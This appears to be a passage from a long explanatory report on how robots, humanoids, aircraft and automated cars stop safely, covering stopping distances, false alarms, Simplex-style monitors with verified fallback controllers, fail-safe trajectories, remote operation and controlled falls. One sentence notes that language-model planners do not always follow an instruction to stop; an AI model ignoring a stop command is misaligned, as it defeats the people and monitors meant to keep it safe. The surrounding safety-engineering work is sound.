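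These calculations assume a known stopping time, which is fair for an arm on a pedestal. In Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell, a light curtain guards the open side, and the distance from the curtain to the hazard follows a simpler standard formula, S = K·T + C, with K fixed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking person. But the stopping time, T, depends on how the humanoid balances and where it is in its stride when the command arrives. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which adds its speed to the person's. If it takes half a second to stop, the person covers 80 cm in that time, and a robot approaching at 0.5 metres per second covers up to 25 cm more. Ding's team limited the robot's speed and where it could walk, used the longest stopping time they measured, and described the result as a worst-case bound, not a certified distance.

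### The cost of stopping too readily

Real faults are rare, so most alarms are false, even with a good detector. This is the drawback of making triggers sensitive enough to fire early, although doing so looks like the safest choice.

In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 vehicles each drive 10 hours a day, for a total of 10,000 vehicle-hours. If the monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours and a real fault occurs once per 10,000 hours, the fleet makes about 10 spurious stops a day and one needed stop. Each vehicle has a false alarm only about once every 100 days, so it probably seems reliable to its passengers. If better hardware halves the rate of real faults but the monitor stays the same, the ratio worsens to 20 spurious stops for each needed one.

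Each of those stops carries the risk of the manoeuvre and of standing wherever the car ends up. Suppose the engineers make the alarm less sensitive, so that it raises one false alarm a day instead of 10 but misses one real fault in five. Over five days, the fleet makes 46 fewer stops and misses one fault. The less sensitive alarm is better only if driving on with that fault does less harm, on average, than 46 stops. That is plausible for a dead rear radar but clearly not for failing brakes, so a single threshold for every kind of fault would be a mistake.

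Engineers can also reduce false alarms by waiting for a second or third reading before they act on the first. This works well against brief glitches, but it adds to the response time. A machine moving at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres during a wait of 0.3 seconds, so the method suits slow machines best. EU law already allows something similar for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a car that only appears to have left its domain, perhaps because its position was briefly inaccurate, has no grounds for going to a minimal risk condition. The car can continue as soon as the system confirms that it is inside the domain. But if the system recognises misuse or damage, the car must go directly to the stopped state.

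### Slowing down, restricting the task or asking for help

Many triggers do not require an immediate full stop. The mildest response is to slow down, as some robot cells already do. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field around the arm. The arm works at normal speed while the warning field is clear, slows in proportion as a person comes closer, and stops when the person reaches the edge of the protective field. If the fields begin at 3 metres and 1 metre, for example, the arm moves at half speed when a person is 2 metres away. A false detection in the outer field therefore slows the work for a few seconds instead of stopping it.

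A better graded response can let a machine get much more done, as an experiment by Parma and colleagues shows. They simulated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), using recorded movements of a person nearby. The baseline controller applied the conventional speed limit, which assumes that the person is always walking towards the arm. It kept stopping, so it completed 41 laps at an average of 15% of the planned speed. Their preferred controller used the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and arm during a stop, and could also bend the arm's path slightly. It completed 789 laps at 81% of the planned speed.

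The faster controller reached only 93% of the points on its path, whereas the baseline reached them all. A variant with no limit on how far it could leave the path was faster still, at 994 laps, but reached only 63% of the points and swung into the operator's workspace. In a test on a physical arm, the preferred controller sometimes could not reverse quickly enough when the person approached at speed, and the arm briefly kept moving towards them when they were already closer than the minimum separation. The authors suggest that a larger safety margin would fix this, but it would also lose some of the extra laps. The gain also depends on how often people come near the arm, and would be much smaller in a cell that few people enter.

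Restricting the task suits a machine that can still work but has lost some of its protection. A car with one of its two power supplies dead still drives as well as before, but the next fault could leave it with no power. It should slow down, refuse new passengers and leave the motorway soon, rather than stop in a live lane or complete a two-hour trip. Kröger and Brettin describe proposals for defining such restrictions in advance, either as a smaller operational design domain that applies after a fault or as a limited one for rare conditions, which might require driving more slowly in freezing weather, for example.

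A car can also get help from a person. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations from a person elsewhere who does not control the vehicle directly. A proposed text for the UN drafting group's guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would give "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" the same meaning: the driving system needs support with tactical functions, such as whether to pass an obstacle, but still does all the driving itself. This is useful when the car is already standing behind a fallen branch and cannot determine whether it may cross the solid line. It is no use for anything urgent, because a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres in the 10 seconds a person might need to understand the scene.

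An immediate stop is still the right response when a graded response would depend on whatever has failed. A car cannot drive slowly to the next exit if it can no longer locate the road, and an arm cannot adjust its speed to a person its sensors no longer detect. Graded schemes therefore need an immediate stop as a fallback. For example, Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as the motors allow when it finds no motion that satisfies all its limits.

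### When may the machine move again?

An arm that stops because a person is near can restart without anybody's approval, because the scanner continuously measures how far away the person is. In the two-zone cell, the arm speeds up as the person walks away. After most other stops, the machine can't verify as easily that the cause has gone. A problem caused by a passing shower or a loose connector can clear up by itself, but the connector will probably fail again.

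The European Commission lets a driverless car leave the minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. The confirmation can come from the car's self-checks "or/and" from an operator, so the wording appears to allow a car to leave the condition without an operator. After an accident, the checks must confirm that the whole vehicle is safe to operate. ISO 23793-1 is stricter, since it always requires a human to interact with the system before operation resumes, according to Kröger and Brettin. Under the 2026 EU amendment, one way for a car to leave the condition during valet parking is for a driver to switch it to manual and drive it.

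The stricter rule seems better for faults and for anything the designers had not considered, because the self-check relies on the same system whose reliability is in question. The network that confidently missed the plywood will find nothing wrong when it checks its own output. The case is weaker for weather, since a car that stopped for heavy rain can measure that the rain has ended. Even then, it should wait until conditions are clearly within its limits before setting off, or it may have to stop again at the next shower.

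Neither rule covers what happens if the cause persists. Kröger and Brettin point out that regulations and standards describe in general terms how a car returns to traffic, but not how to remove one that is still defective or how to handle partial failures. The 6 km/h move that an operator can request under the EU regulation may be enough to get the car from the lane to the shoulder, but reaching an exit 2 km away would take 20 minutes.

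In their account, the remote operator can leave the car where it is, let it drive to a better place with whatever functions still work, or return it to normal traffic. The right choice depends on where and why the car stopped.

When a car stops in a motorway lane, the operator needs to decide quickly whether to move it. If a subsystem has failed, the operator should check whether the car can still reach the shoulder. Moving it could make matters worse, because the connection might drop halfway, the damaged car might swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who have got used to a stationary obstacle may not expect it to start moving. If the car stopped because it reached the edge of its operating domain or met something unexpected, it may not be damaged, and the operator should check at once whether it can continue the trip.

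On the hard shoulder, the operator usually has more time and less reason to act. A car that stopped for rain may be able to drive again once the rain ends, but it would have to accelerate from a standstill into fast traffic. Kröger and Brettin accept that an operator may judge this too dangerous and leave a working car where it is. In towns, traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles, so staying put and moving off are both less risky. Kröger and Brettin stress that their risk comparisons are illustrations without measured values. They also recognise that an operator may face two unacceptable options, staying in a dangerous position or making a dangerous move, and that the choice could have legal consequences.

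National rules divide the work between operator and car differently. According to Kröger and Brettin, in Germany and Switzerland the car proposes manoeuvres and the operator checks them, then accepts one or chooses among several. Under the German rules, the stationary car can also request an alternative from the operator, but it carries this out only if its own system accepts it. If the system can't move the car, the Swiss rules require a driver on site.

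All of these arrangements depend on the operator understanding a situation that they can't see directly. Kröger and Brettin expect errors, because the operator has little to do for long periods and then must suddenly make a difficult decision, possibly while responsible for several vehicles. A monitor that produces 10 spurious stops for each needed one makes that decision harder, since the operator learns that the car is nearly always fine. Most of the operator's information comes from the stranded car. If the power supply has failed, the cameras and the radio link may have failed with it, just when the operator needs to know whether the car can still steer.

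## How can a machine stop safely when its AI controller has failed?

A fallback controller is useful only if it takes over while a safe stop is still possible. So in the usual design, a complex controller, often a learned one, does the task while a monitor checks its next action. If that action would leave the machine unable to stop safely, the simpler fallback controller, which engineers have verified, takes over.

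### A simple controller behind a complex one

The design is older than its use with AI. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and its use in aerospace to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha summed up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the approach with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, but can't prove the same for a much faster one. They can still use the fast program, because it is easy to check whether a list is in order. If the fast program's answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually quick.

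A steering command is harder to check than a list, since there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command, which is easier to determine. It rejects the command if the simple controller might not be able to do so, and otherwise accepts it without knowing whether it is right. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has its own complex flight software and a second controller derived from the Boeing 747's, a design with over 25 years of service. The aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the older design can handle.

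A state is called *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from that state onward. Some states look safe but are not recoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable states, which the car reaches well before the wall.

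Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes *runtime assurance*, which limits the behaviour of complex software while it runs. Designers can use it instead of, or in addition to, proving beforehand that the software is correct. The monitor and the fallback controller, which the standard calls a recovery function, must both be as trustworthy as the task demands. That is achievable for a short program but rarely for a large neural network. An aircraft may rely on runtime assurance only where a monitor can detect the software's misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM also tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main controller.

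### One control cycle

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 37.5 metres ahead. As in the earlier stopping-distance example, its brakes act after half a second and slow it by 4 m/s², so it needs 35.6 metres to stop. The AI controller has failed to recognise the lorry, but a separate radar measures the distance to it. The system repeats this cycle every 0.1 seconds:

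1. The *input manager* checks the sensor data. It discards impossible values and compares readings with one another. If the distance to the lorry doubled within one cycle, for example, it would mark the reading as invalid.
2. The AI controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s².
3. The *safety monitor* predicts where that command would leave the car at the end of the cycle: 36.0 metres from the lorry, at 15.2 metres per second.
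4. The monitor calculates how much room a stop from there would leave. The car would need 36.5 metres and have only 36.0, so it would be half a metre short.
5. The *switch* disconnects the AI controller and connects the fallback controller, which brakes at once. From its present position the car still has 37.5 metres, so it stops with almost two metres to spare.

The switching condition in this example is

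h = D − (v·t + v²/(2a)) < ε

where D is the predicted distance to the lorry, the part in brackets is the stopping distance from the predicted speed, and ε is a safety margin. If the AI controller had proposed to hold its speed, h would have been about 0.4 metres. The monitor would have accepted that with a margin of 0.2 metres and rejected it with a margin of half a metre.

The monitor has to look ahead because the fallback controller can't undo a bad command. If the monitor had let the car accelerate and checked afterwards, the car would already have been too close to stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin, which multiplies the state's maximum rate of change by the length of a cycle. A larger margin also covers sensor errors but causes more unnecessary stops.

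The system also needs a rule for returning control to the AI controller. If it returns control as soon as h recovers, the AI controller may repeat its mistake, and control will switch back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents this by keeping the simple controller in charge for a minimum time. Hobbs and colleagues also describe "latched" systems, in which the backup stays in control until a set condition is met, such as a person's approval. A latched system suits a safe stop better, because the fault that caused the stop may still be present.

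### Always keeping a stopping path

With a stationary lorry, the monitor needs to check only one distance. In moving traffic, the states from which a car can stop change constantly, so nobody can work them out in advance. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff have the car calculate a new stopping path in every planning cycle.

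The main planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path that assumes other road users will behave in the most likely way. A separate safety layer calculates every place those road users could legally reach in the next few seconds. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid all of those places. From there it tries to plan a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency path that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as stopped in a suitable place. If the layer finds a fail-safe trajectory, the car may follow the new plan up to that point. If it doesn't, the car keeps to the last plan that passed this check, including its emergency path.

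Pek and Althoff sketch a proof by induction that the car then always has a safe path to follow. The proof shows that the claim holds at the start, and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next:

- *At the start*, the car is standing still. If its first plan fails the check, it stays where it is.
- *In any later cycle*, assume that the car is following a plan that passed and therefore ends in an emergency path. If the new plan passes, it brings an emergency path of its own. If the new plan fails, the car still has the old one. Either way, it enters the next cycle with a verified path.

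The old path remains valid because the layer checked it against everything other road users might legally do. Suppose a van is waiting at a side road. The planner predicts that it will keep waiting, but the emergency path accounts for the possibility that it pulls out. If the van pulls out, the next plan fails the check and the car brakes along the emergency path. If the van then stops again, a new plan can pass the check and the car drives on.

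Some recent planners have a weaker fallback. *Mosaic* (2026) brakes in a straight line when none of its candidate paths passes verification, and *AutoAgent0* (2026) also brakes when it has no acceptable path. Braking is a sensible last resort, but neither system requires it to pass the check, so the car isn't guaranteed to have enough room to stop.

### How the guarantee can fail

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW. For one demonstration they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and put a foam car in the lane. The BMW accelerated towards the foam car, and the safety layer stopped it just in front. They also ran the layer on recordings of a person driving 17 km in and around Munich, to see how often it would have stepped in. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. In about half of those cases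 the situation really was unsafe, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. The others were false alarms, mostly because the layer's predictions did not yet include right-of-way rules. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%.

The tests show that the method is fast enough for a real car and does not intervene all the time, but there are far too few of them to show that it prevents accidents. That claim relies on the proof, which depends on three assumptions.

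The first assumption is that the car can brake as hard as planned. If wet leaves halve the deceleration, the braking distance doubles, and the verified path no longer keeps the car clear of obstacles. The layer that checks plans could always assume poor grip, but then it would reject many plans that are safe on a dry road.

The second assumption is that other people obey the traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the law. Someone who runs a red light can still hit it. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, drops the assumption for a road user only after that person breaks a rule. The assumption also covers drivers behind the car, who are supposed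 to keep a safe distance. A stopping path can therefore pass the check and still end in a rear-end collision, which could hurt people in both cars even though the other driver would be legally at fault.

The third is correct perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and the safety layer works from the resulting list. If the list omits the pedestrian carrying the plywood, the layer will approve a path that hits them. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) extends the method to road users hidden from view, for example behind a parked van. Its guarantee also requires that the car start in a safe state and that the calculation never underestimate where others could go.

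### What the stop needs to work on its own

A good stopping path is useless if the fault that disabled the AI controller also disabled the brakes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the complex and simple controllers run on one computer, an operating system crash stops both. Sha therefore sets three conditions: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must always run on time, and it must keep working under every fault the designers have planned for.

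Applied to the whole machine, these conditions call for some duplication:

- *Power.* The fallback controller needs its own supply, isolated so that a short circuit in the main one can't drain both.
- *Computing.* A separate processor is the obvious answer. Sha's group planned to put the simple controller directly onto a programmable chip, where a failure of the operating system can't affect it.
- *Sensing.* The fallback controller needs at least enough sensors of its own to know how fast the machine is moving and what is in front of it.
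- *Brakes.* A second braking system can be weaker than the first, but the monitor has to allow for that. If the backup manages only 2 m/s², the car needs 63.8 metres to stop from 15 metres per second instead of 35.6, and has to keep its distance accordingly.

Pek and colleagues suggest storing the car's last verified emergency path in redundant memory. The car follows this path if the planning computer or the safety layer fails, so they consider a second computer for the safety layer unnecessary. This works because the stored path already allows for what other road users may do. But the car still needs a working controller to follow the path, a way to measure its own position, and steering and brakes that respond.

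The signal that starts the stop also needs its own route, because a message on a busy network can arrive late or get lost. Emergency-stop circuits on machinery usually carry a current during normal operation, so a cut wire stops a robot arm just as pressing the button does. In a moving car, an interrupted current has to start the fallback controller instead of cutting the power.

The kind of timer that detects a lost radio link can also detect a crashed computer inside the machine. Hobbs and colleagues recommend monitoring each component for a missing "heartbeat" signal. If the AI computer sends one every 50 milliseconds and the monitor allows for three missed beats, it detects a crash after about 150 milliseconds, which adds 2.25 metres to the stopping distance at 15 metres per second. The heartbeat should come from the planning program, since the operating system could keep sending one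 after the planner has frozen. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) avoids this problem by using each new plan as the heartbeat. If the robot has no new plan when its planning time runs out, it brakes and stays stopped until it has one.

### Why the planner's cooperation is not enough

A stop that relies on the AI planner may fail when it matters most, because a planner that is frozen or wrong may not respond to the instruction or may carry it out badly. Language models used as planners add another risk, because they do not always follow an instruction to stop. Telling the planner to stop would still be simpler, and a working planner may well choose a better stopping place than a simple controller could, because it often has the best information about the surroundings.

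Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2016 incident in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, but he could not respond. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the complex controller in this case, and the automatic system could save the aircraft because, unlike the radio calls, it did not depend on him being conscious.

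The AI planner can still help, provided the stop doesn't depend on it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the safety layer first reports which limits the plan violates and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car uses it and may avoid an unnecessary full stop. If not, the safety layer overrides the planner. The request must have a deadline, because the car keeps moving while the planner calculates.

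### Remote driving and the lost link

A remotely driven car has the same weakness, but its controller is a person. In May 2026, Brettin and colleagues proposed in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that remote driving be allowed only where the vehicle could carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without its connection to the remote driver.

One example is a self-driving car that reaches roadworks it was not designed to handle. It calls a remote operator, who starts steering it through, but the connection drops halfway. The car's own driving system is an unsafe backup because it could not cope with the roadworks in the first place, and nobody knows what it would do there. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

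Braking in a straight line does not solve the problem. In an earlier study, several of the same authors simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road with another car behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that straight-line braking could not count as safe. They also cite a BSI standard on remote operation, which describes such braking as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre" in many situations.

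One proposal is a dedicated system whose only task is to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The proposal departs from ISO 23793-1, which treats this manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system. Remote driving could then extend the car's range, but only to places the dedicated system can handle. Companies would no longer have to prove that a mobile network never fails, which is probably impossible because they don't control the masts or the number of users.

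The rule seems right, and stopping in roadworks is easier than driving through them. But whoever builds the system still has to solve the hardest part, which is making the car recognise workers, barriers and a lane that has moved. The paper illustrates the proposal with a worked example but doesn't test it, and says that no system built solely for this purpose exists yet. It also acknowledges that emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster, might justify driving outside the permitted area.

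### Shared blind spots

In all of these designs, the monitor and the fallback controller may make the same mistakes as the AI. If all three rely on the network that mistook the plywood for background, the monitor will approve the AI's plan and the fallback controller won't brake for the pedestrian.

A monitor that checks only whether the AI is consistent with itself can miss an error that the AI makes consistently. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), for example, checks whether a driving model's path matches the manoeuvre it has described in words. This can expose a model that describes braking while planning to accelerate, but not one whose description and path both fail to account for a pedestrian. Using another AI model as the checker carries a similar risk, and *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists the checker's misinterpretations and hallucinations among the unsolved problems.

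A better answer is to make the monitor work differently. The safety layer of Bansal and colleagues uses a conventional program that groups laser measurements into solid objects. It doesn't try to identify them, so it needs no training images and can't mistake plywood for background. It can only miss things for reasons of geometry, and engineers can calculate those. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

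y ≥ k·x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With made-up values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, an obstacle 36 metres away has to be at least 56 cm tall. The car in the earlier example could therefore stop for an adult but perhaps not for a 30 cm kerbstone, which the program is sure to detect only within 10 metres. To stop in that distance, the car would have to drive at about 26 km/h.

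This makes the shared blind spots smaller and easier to describe, but does not remove them. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, and it assumes the laser scanner works. If the AI uses the same scanner, dirt on the lens can mislead both the AI and the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use the AI's lane detection, so that it doesn't brake for objects outside the car's path. They argue this is safe under stated conditions, such as that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's results. This condition prevents errors from passing between the two, but a fault in a shared sensor could still affect both.

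The fallback controller involves a similar trade-off. One that only brakes in its lane needs little perception, so it shares few blind spots with the AI, but it may leave the car in live traffic. One that can reach the hard shoulder stops the car in a better place, but it has to recognise lanes, gaps and parked vehicles, which the AI may have just failed to do. A car can carry both and use the simpler one when its perception of the road becomes unreliable. But it needs a reliable way to detect this, and the sensors it would use may be the ones that have failed.

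## How do legged robots and aircraft stop safely?

A drone needs working motors until it has landed under control, and a walking robot needs them until it has lowered itself to the ground under control or settled into a pose that holds without power. Cars don't have this problem because they stay on their wheels however they stop.

### Why a biped falls without power

A legged robot standing still keeps its balance only while its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover, because the ground can push its feet up but can't hold them down. An arm bolted to the floor can lean a long way because the bolts hold its base down.

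When the robot starts to tip forward, its ankle motors press the toes down and push the body back. The foot's length limits this correction. If a 66 kg robot has toes 15 cm in front of its ankles, the ankles together can supply at most about 97 newton-metres, however strong the motors are, because any more torque lifts the heels.

A simple model shows how quickly an uncorrected lean grows. It treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height h above the floor:

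x″ = (g/h)·x

Here x is the horizontal distance between the mass and the point that supports it, x″ is its acceleration and g is gravitational acceleration. With h at 0.8 metres, a robot that starts from rest 2 cm off balance is 33 cm off balance one second later.

Without power, the knees and hips also fold. Brakes in the joints would prevent that, but the rigid robot could still tip over the edge of a foot. Prather and Keller conclude that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable. The pose might hold on a level floor with both feet down, but a bump could still knock the robot over.

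The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's count is 163 cm tall. If a uniform rigid rod of that height toppled over, its top would hit the floor at 6.9 metres per second (25 km/h). A real robot bends and doesn't fall exactly like a rod, but it can still injure someone, and Prather and Keller warn that it could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

### Ways to stop a humanoid

The best option is a stable stance with both feet on the ground. A walking robot has to lose its momentum first, which may take another step. In the same simple model, it comes to rest if it places its foot at a distance

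d = v·√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed. Engineers call this spot the capture point. At 0.5 metres per second it is 14 cm ahead, but at 1.5 metres per second it is 43 cm ahead, possibly where a person is standing. Prather and Keller note that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, yet a humanoid may have to recoil or swing its arms to stay upright. (Sun and colleagues' monitor tries to predict whether such a stop will succeed.)

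Prather and Keller suggest, as an example, keeping a zone around the robot in case it falls at any moment. The zone's radius equals the robot's height, and the zone extends further in the direction the robot is moving. If someone approaches the zone, the robot stands almost still, in a pose from which it would fall away from them. This works for one person but not when there are two people on opposite sides.

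Crouching or sitting first reduces the danger of a fall. A 66 kg robot with its centre of mass 80 cm above the floor can release about 520 joules in a fall, and lowering the centre of mass to 40 cm halves that. A seated robot may also stay in place without power. MIT Technology Review describes a stop that gives the robot a set time to reach a safe state, during which it may drop what it is carrying and get down on all fours before shutting down. But the load could land on someone's foot, the folding joints could crush a hand, and people could trip over the robot.

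An early stop system for Digit, Agility Robotics' warehouse humanoid, added a hazard. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the safety controller was outside the robot, and Digit could fall when communication between them failed. The company then put a safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that this computer's safety functions meet performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots. That rating covers failures in the control system, not the robot's chance of keeping its balance. A category 1 stop ends with the power off, so by then Digit needs to be in a pose it can hold without power.

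Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and kept its deployed robots behind barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which is designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. However, the article describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

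A robot that can't balance but still has working motors can damp its joints. The motors then resist movement without holding a pose, so the legs give way slowly. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, from the manual for a four-legged robot, the emergency button on the robot's back has this effect. The robot may settle to the floor, and users should allow about a metre for it to stop on flat ground. The emergency button in the app cuts motor power instead. The legs don't lock, so the robot can slide or roll on a slope.

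Damping suits a low four-legged robot better than a biped. It slows a biped's knees as they fold but does not bring the centre of mass back over the feet, so the robot may topple in the direction it was already leaning and hit anyone standing there.

The last option is a controlled fall. The robot can no longer stay up, but it can still influence how it lands.

### SafeFall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects an unavoidable fall and then takes over from the walking controller of a Unitree G1, a small humanoid with 29 joints in the version used. The system is structured like the fallback designs for cars, except that its fallback controller is also learned.

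The monitor is a small neural network with a short memory. It reads the tilt and rotation of the pelvis and the position and speed of every joint, and classifies the robot as safe or falling. To train and test it, Meng and colleagues simulated 81,920 walks and disturbed each with one to three of six problems: sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, control delays and errors in the robot's assumed physical properties. They labelled the first two-thirds of each walk "safe" and the last moments before impact "falling". They left out the stretch in between because the exact point at which a stumble becomes a fall is unclear.

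The length of the "falling" period sets a trade-off between warning time and false alarms. With 0.1 seconds, the network gave 0.29 seconds of warning on average and misclassified 0.04% of stable states. With 0.2 seconds, the figures were 0.41 seconds and 0.06%, and with 0.4 seconds they were 0.70 seconds and 0.16%. (The paper's text attributes the middle result to the 0.1-second version, but its table lists it under 0.2.)

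The network runs 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, so an error rate of 0.06% would mean 108 false alarms an hour, each of which could make a healthy robot throw itself down. Ordinary walking should produce far fewer, since the simulated walks were full of pushes and slips. The physical push tests produced no false alarms. But these tests do not give the number of unnecessary falls per working day, which a warehouse operator needs to know.

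The protective controller learned by trial and error in simulation, using a score that penalised hard impacts, overloaded joints and excessive torque. An impact on the head or hands, which hold expensive sensors and delicate mechanisms, counted 1,000 times as much as one on a shin. An impact on the torso, thighs or elbows counted half as much as one on a shin. Training began with random poses just above the floor and moved on to states the monitor had classified as falls.

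Meng and colleagues then compared four responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls, with starting speeds of up to 4 metres per second. The forces are the average peaks, in newtons:

| Response | Contact force | Joint force | Impacts on head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 | 4,096 | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 | 3,064 | 82% |
| Damp the joints | 3,138 | 2,844 | 56% |
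| SafeFall | 1,279 | 1,361 | 0.7% |

SafeFall's headline reductions of 68% in contact force and 67% in joint force are relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk while it falls. Damping is a fairer comparison because robots already use it as an emergency response. Compared with damping, SafeFall reduced contact force by 59% and joint force by 52%. Joint force varied widely, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average, so some falls were still hard.

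Most of the benefit remained when the walking controller changed. On a gait the protective controller had not been trained on, peak joint force was 48.9% lower than with damping, and peak contact force was 50.0% lower. The protective controller needed no changes, but Meng and colleagues had to retrain the monitor because the new gait moved the body differently. An operator who updates the walking software may therefore have to retrain and retest the monitor, which determines when to fall.

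The tests on the physical robot covered pushes, a misstep off a 30 cm platform and a trip while running at 3 metres per second. SafeFall reduced the peak impulse by 22.1% compared with damping, from 367.1 to 286.1 newton-seconds. Impulse is force multiplied by time, so a robot that spreads its landing over a longer period can halve the peak force without halving the impulse. The result supports the simulations but does not confirm the 50% reductions in force. SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs, where a fall could do the most damage.

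### Two other fall controllers

Two other 2025 studies that used the G1 also found that going limp is a poor way to fall. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 162 set-ups. In 144 of them the robot was pushed while standing or walking, and in the other 18 a leg motor failed while it walked. Cutting all torque gave the worst results on all three damage measures. Their learned controller had the lowest contact forces and kinetic energy, but it drove joints against their end stops harder than simply holding the starting pose did.

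Shi and colleagues' falling controller learned to form a triangle with each arm, which spreads the load. When they instead rewarded the robot directly for bracing with its arms, it held them straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. The triangle worked in a physical test, but the team switched on the controller at the same moment a researcher pushed the robot, so the test did not show whether the robot could detect a fall by itself.

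Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, trained one controller to avoid falls, soften them and stand up afterwards, starting from five human demonstrations. In simulated falls, a robot without torque had the highest accelerations and joint forces. The real robot stood up in 10 out of 10 attempts on a mat and 8 out of 10 on slippery plastic sheets. With the manufacturer's controller, it stood up 10 times on the mat and 7 on the sheets, so the improvement in these simple conditions was small. In another demonstration, the robot kept its balance after half a second without motor torque, so a brief power cut doesn't always end in a fall.

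### Would a softer fall hurt people less?

A robot that lands more slowly and with less force should, other things being equal, do less harm to someone underneath. But all three studies were designed to protect the robot, and none included a test in which it fell on a crash-test dummy. The kinetic energy that Shi and colleagues measured is the closest to a measure of danger to others, because it indicates how much damage a moving part could do on impact.

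Protecting the robot can also conflict with protecting people. SafeFall keeps the head and hands away from the ground by landing on sturdier parts, such as the elbows and torso. If the robot fell on a child, those hard parts would hit the child first. The robot's movements also include turning the waist by 180 degrees, which could swing an arm into someone otherwise out of reach. None of the three controllers senses its surroundings, so none can steer a fall away from a person. The 0.41 seconds of warning allows about 20 commands to the motors but gives a bystander hardly any time to move.

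The G1 is also small, at 1.3 metres and 35 kg according to Xu and colleagues. If each robot's centre of mass is at half its height, the average humanoid would release about 2.4 times as much energy as the G1 in a fall. Once it is lying on someone, its full weight of nearly 650 newtons may press on them. The established force limits for contact between robots and people are for single arms on fixed or stable bases, and Prather and Keller describe the equivalent limits for humanoids as "completely unknown".

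A robot that stands up again automatically saves an operator work in an empty warehouse, but if it pushes itself up with its arms, it could crush a person caught beneath it. Standing up automatically would also conflict with the rule that a machine stays stopped after an emergency stop until someone resets it.

Prather and Keller propose testing whether a disturbed robot can fall in a chosen direction. They also suggest soft contact surfaces, a low centre of mass, airbags and, in hazardous areas, overhead gantries. Unlike a learned fall, padding works even when the controller and battery have failed.

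### The standard for self-balancing robots

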